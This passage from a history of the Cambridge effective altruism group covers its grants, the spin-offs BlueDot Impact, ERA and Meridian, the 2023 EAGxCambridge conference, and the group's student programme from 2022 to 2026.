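In January 2022 the group also received $5,000 for a forecasting tournament. Judging by the name and date, this was probably "China and Global Cooperation", which opened on 1 March on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Metaculus' *China and Global Cooperation* (2022) describes the tournament's aim as helping the great powers to cooperate on the world's biggest problems. The 34 questions covered subjects such as the use of China's currency abroad and how often Japan's air force would respond to Chinese aircraft. The prizes came to $2,500, of which the winner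 received $687, according to *Winners of the China and Global Cooperation Tournament*.

The last of these grants came from the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund that accepted only 29% of the applications it considered in that round. In March or April 2022 it gave the company $130,000 for a year's work on alternative proteins. The company planned mainly to repeat the AI safety course with a different subject, as the Alternative Protein Fundamentals Program, and the money was for staff and facilitators. Greig, Beck and colleagues (2022) wrote in *March - April 2022* that they thought there was a reasonable chance the course would lead people to spend more years on research in the field, which might reduce factory farming.

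They also expected to learn from the attempt even if it failed, because Erwan had written openly about the summer course. The organizers were developing similar courses on climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security. No known figures show how many people took the protein course or what they did afterwards, so it is unclear whether the format worked as well for other subjects as it had for AI.

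## Separate organizations and the remaining group, 2022 to 2026

By spring 2022, EA Cambridge had a local group, online courses and an office, and it had raised the first money for a summer research fellowship. BlueDot Impact took over the courses in 2022, a new organization called ERA took over the fellowship from 2023, and the company that held the group's grants became Meridian in 2024. EA Cambridge continued as one of several projects based at Meridian's office, with a paid organizer and a student committee.

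### BlueDot Impact

Dewi Erwan, Will Saunter and Jamie Bernardi founded BlueDot Impact, and Bernardi calls the other two "co-founders" in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*. The team had mainly run the AI safety and alternative protein courses until then, and BlueDot Impact said it set up the new organization "so that we could focus solely on the courses". This fits Erwan's complaint after the summer of 2021 that the course had suffered because it lacked a proper team. The founders had spent the months before the announcement building a team and working with teaching experts to make the discussions more engaging.

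The announcement is undated but probably comes from the last months of 2022. Beneath it, a member of the team mentioned talks "in August and September of this year", and BlueDot Impact gives 2022 as its founding year. Open Philanthropy had already supported the plan in June 2022 and later added £300,000.

The talks were with another organization called BlueDot, which worked in biosecurity, a subject the Cambridge team also meant to teach. The founders kept the name because the people they surveyed strongly preferred it. One commenter with contacts in both organizations was "a little annoyed".

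Erwan was still a director of the Cambridge company after it changed its name in May 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*. BlueDot Impact, where he is chief executive, moved to London in 2023 and made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026. It has a staff of 20, has raised $71 million and has taught more than 10,000 people. It counts a 2022 course with 400 participants as its first on AI safety, which leaves out the 2021 rounds.

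Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, an advertisement for a public interview, summarizes the story as "From a Cambridge student group to training thousands of people in AI Safety". This slightly understates the starting point, since the group had a company and full-time staff by the time the founders left.

### The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative and ERA

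The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) had a looser link to EA Cambridge. It began in April 2021 to encourage research on existential risks. Nandini Shiralkar, then an engineering student at Cambridge, probably founded it, since ERA dates its own founding to 2021 and credits her with it.

EA Cambridge had received the grant for CERI's first summer fellowship, but CERI described itself as a project at the university. EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* describes it as a network of academics and students there. By July 2022, a much richer funder, Open Philanthropy, had given nearly $750,000 for the fellowship, about 15 times the first grant.

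On 13 December 2022, *Announcing ERA* (nandini, 2022), evidently by Shiralkar, introduced the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), a new non-profit project that would run the fellowship from then on. It presents ERA as a spin-off from CERI and does not mention EA Cambridge. Students alone had been running some of CERI's projects, but the fellowship also needed full-time staff. ERA would concentrate on the fellowship, and CERI would become a student group again.

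The new name was meant to end confusion with similar bodies called CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. One commenter thought the name lost prestige by dropping "Cambridge". ERA replied that it might want to run programmes elsewhere.

Another commenter objected to how CERI chose its fellows. About 650 people had applied for 24 places, the applications took a long time to complete, and unsuccessful applicants apparently received no feedback. ERA replied that the form was long partly so that applicants would explore the field and organize their thoughts, and that several had said they learned from it. Someone who had spent many hours on an application agreed. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could still have used a few lines on what their proposals lacked.

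In January 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £661,720 for the fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* (2023). That summer, 24 researchers took part. ERA was by then a "fiscally sponsored" project of the research organization Rethink Priorities, which provided its legal and financial home. ERA was therefore legally separate from the Cambridge company, although it was later based in the company's office.

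ERA narrowed its focus to AI in 2024, having previously also covered nuclear war, climate change and biosecurity. It cited the AI researchers in Cambridge who could act as mentors and the success of its former fellows. Four of the six alumni it had profiled worked on AI safety. ERA chose those six itself, so the profiles are weak evidence, and it acknowledged that they "say little" about fellows in other fields. The supply of mentors is a better reason. ERA later added biosecurity again, mostly where it overlaps with AI. It has supported more than 200 researchers since 2021, and its past research managers include Erwan and Bernardi.

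### The 2023 conference

Cambridge's first conference on effective altruism, EAGxCambridge, took place at the Guildhall from 17 to 19 March 2023. Local organizers run EAGx conferences with support from CEA. The organizers planned for 500 people, according to EAGxCambridge, but the number who came is unknown.

No known source shows a formal link between EAGxCambridge and EA Cambridge. In November 2022, the conference had a core team of Harriet Patterson and Ray Amjad and advertised for up to four more organizers at CEA's standard rate of £27 an hour. Its main aim was to connect people in the movement across the UK, so it differed from the group's own events in more than size.

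CEA judges its conferences mainly by how many new "connections" attendees make, meaning people they would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. The organizers of EAGxCambridge estimated from a survey that it produced about 4,200, at £53 each. That implies a total cost of roughly £220,000, of which about £40,000 went to the core organizers. Attendees thought some 1,700 of these connections might help their work, though the organizers warned that people are poor judges of this.

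Thirty per cent of survey respondents said they had resolved to work full-time for an effective altruism organization or in one of the movement's main fields, and 14.5% planned to found an organization. The respondents stated these intentions at the end of an exciting weekend, and the organizers advised taking them with "a pinch of salt". The organizers had also heard of a few internships and research collaborations that came out of the conference. These reports are firmer evidence than the stated intentions, but they are anecdotal.

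A commenter who worked in global health was disappointed at how little of the programme covered it. The lead organizer agreed that the team had not offered enough variety. One team member had specialized in AI halfway through the planning, so the list of possible speakers filled up with AI researchers. When the programme looked thin shortly before the conference, the team invited people from that list. The bias came more from haste than from policy. Of the 19 talks CEA put online, about four were on AI and three were on air pollution, vaccines and health data, though these may not be typical of the whole programme.

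### Meridian and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub

Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, the company that had received the group's grants, moved its registered address from Anglesey, in Wales, to 53-54 Sidney Street, Cambridge, on 23 March 2023. Robert Harling became a director on 1 June. Amrit Sidhu-Brar resigned as secretary the same day, and Eve McCormick left the board four days later. Companies House recorded the company's new name, Meridian Impact CIC, on 8 May 2024.

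Harling had run the effective altruism group at the University of Warwick as a student and worked as an economic consultant in London. He was EA Cambridge's community manager before he became director of the Meridian office.

The name change has caused some confusion. *Introducing Meridian, Cambridge's hub for impact-driven projects and people* (Meridian, 2024) describes the organization as "formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge", but also lists Effective Altruism Cambridge among the projects Meridian hosts or supports. These descriptions can both be true because the company gave up the old name, while the local group kept it and stayed in the building. The other projects listed were CERI, the ERA fellowship, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub.

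In December 2024, Meridian had 30 standing desks and more than 100 members, including students, researchers and people from think tanks. Membership was free because Open Philanthropy funded Meridian. According to Good Ventures' *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024), Open Philanthropy awarded it £717,807 in September 2024 to cover events, office costs and salaries over three years, or about £239,000 a year. If the three years began with the award, the money will run out around September 2027.

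The programmes Meridian advertised for January 2025 were still fairly mixed. They included a reading group on global health and development, a biosecurity working group, a careers programme and a course on the long-term future. A fellowship called Odyssey was to study why some small groups in the past, such as the early Christians, had been unusually right about the future. The most ambitious programme, MARS, was in AI safety and paired students with research mentors around the world.

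MARS belonged to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The hub's founding date and founders are unknown, so it may or may not have grown out of EA Cambridge, but the same company was behind both. In an undated grant, Open Philanthropy gave Cambridge Effective Altruism £21,200 for "Cambridge AI Safety Labs", which would pair students with experienced supervisors, much as MARS later did. The hub itself received £164,884, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs*.

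In early 2025, Meridian Impact CIC employed the hub's staff. Harrison, a co-director, advertised in *What I love about AI safety fieldbuilding at Cambridge* for another full-time leader at about £45,000 to £56,000 a year. CEA's default pay for a full-time local organizer in 2018 was much lower. Harrison argued that people who build the field often influence it more than individual researchers do, for example by choosing who will mentor newcomers. This is plausible, but Harrison was trying to fill a post and gave no specific cases.

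As of August 2026, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub was still listed with the Students' Union. Besides MARS, it offered a six-week introductory programme, discussions of research papers and social events. The online course had moved to BlueDot Impact, but students in Cambridge still had more ways to get involved in AI safety than the reading group had offered in 2020.

Meridian also moved further towards AI. In April 2025, Meridian and the hub invited researchers to Cambridge for a week to turn AI safety ideas into fundable proposals. By 2026, Meridian was offering residencies of three to 12 months, according to its *Visiting Researcher*.

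Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Richard Moulange and Glen Webster joined the company as directors in May 2026. Moulange is probably the former ERA research manager of that name. The company then had six directors, ten employees and current assets of about £3 million, according to figures drawn from Companies House filings. Those assets were about four times the 2024 grant for Meridian, so the company must have had other large sources of money. It is unclear whether Harling still runs the office.

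### What EA Cambridge kept

Jim Buhler followed Harling as EA Cambridge's community manager. Buhler had run the French effective altruism group and had just finished a master's degree in moral philosophy, with a thesis on the risk of suffering on a vast scale. The student president was James Lester, a third-year economics student at Emmanuel College. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee* lists both men but is undated. It was online by May 2024 and probably describes the academic year 2023–24, because it lists Harling as director of the Meridian office.

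Lester had joined as a first-year through the group's introductory fellowship, which must have been running in about 2021–22. Olivia Benoit, who mainly ran CERI, also helped with EA Cambridge, so the group and CERI still shared people after ERA had taken over the fellowship.

By then the group was thanking Open Philanthropy for making "a significant part" of its work possible. The amount of funding is unknown. The committee did not mention CEA, which had been the group's main funder in 2019.

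By November 2025, Jian Xin was director and full-time organizer, and Mike Wilson, a philosophy student, was president. Five other students had specific jobs, such as leading a working group on global health. It is unclear who pays Jian Xin's salary. The organizers had written community guidelines. In EA Cambridge's *What We Do*, they admitted that guidelines alone would not stop people from feeling unwelcome or unsafe, and invited them to report problems anonymously. The admission was sensible, since women had told McCormick years earlier that they felt uncomfortable at the group's socials.

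The same page calls EA Cambridge "a student group based in Cambridge University". The group also called itself a community "mostly made of students" in an invitation to the 2023 freshers' fair, and says on its forum page that it includes both students and non-students. Even its entry with the Students' Union describes "a community of people in Cambridge, UK". These differences in wording do not correspond to a clear change in membership.

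EA Cambridge listed its programme with the Students' Union under the heading "Easter 2025", but the dates and days of the week in it match October 2025. The group held short talks and dinner on Wednesday evenings, and members could work together at Meridian on Saturday afternoons. It also offered outside speakers, discussion groups and individual careers advice. Everything was free. The dinners were open to non-students, but the main introductory course, the Project-Based Fellowship, was only for students at the university.

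The fellowship took about two and a half hours a week. Participants discussed how to compare ways of doing good, how much those ways differ, whose interests count and what the future might hold. Only the fifth week, "Smarter than Us", was evidently about AI. Participants then worked on their own research projects with a mentor.

In the following term they would present the projects at a poster conference and could compete for a £2,000 prize. In the 2021 AI safety course, the projects came at the end and many participants never finished them. The deadline, audience and possible prize may help more participants finish, but no results are known.

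EA Cambridge hosted seven of 20 consecutive events on a calendar that Meridian published, apparently for the autumn of 2025. The seven were three working sessions with pastries, three socials and an online event about hope for the future. The other 13 were AI safety classes, talks or socials, one of them shared with the Biosecurity Hub.
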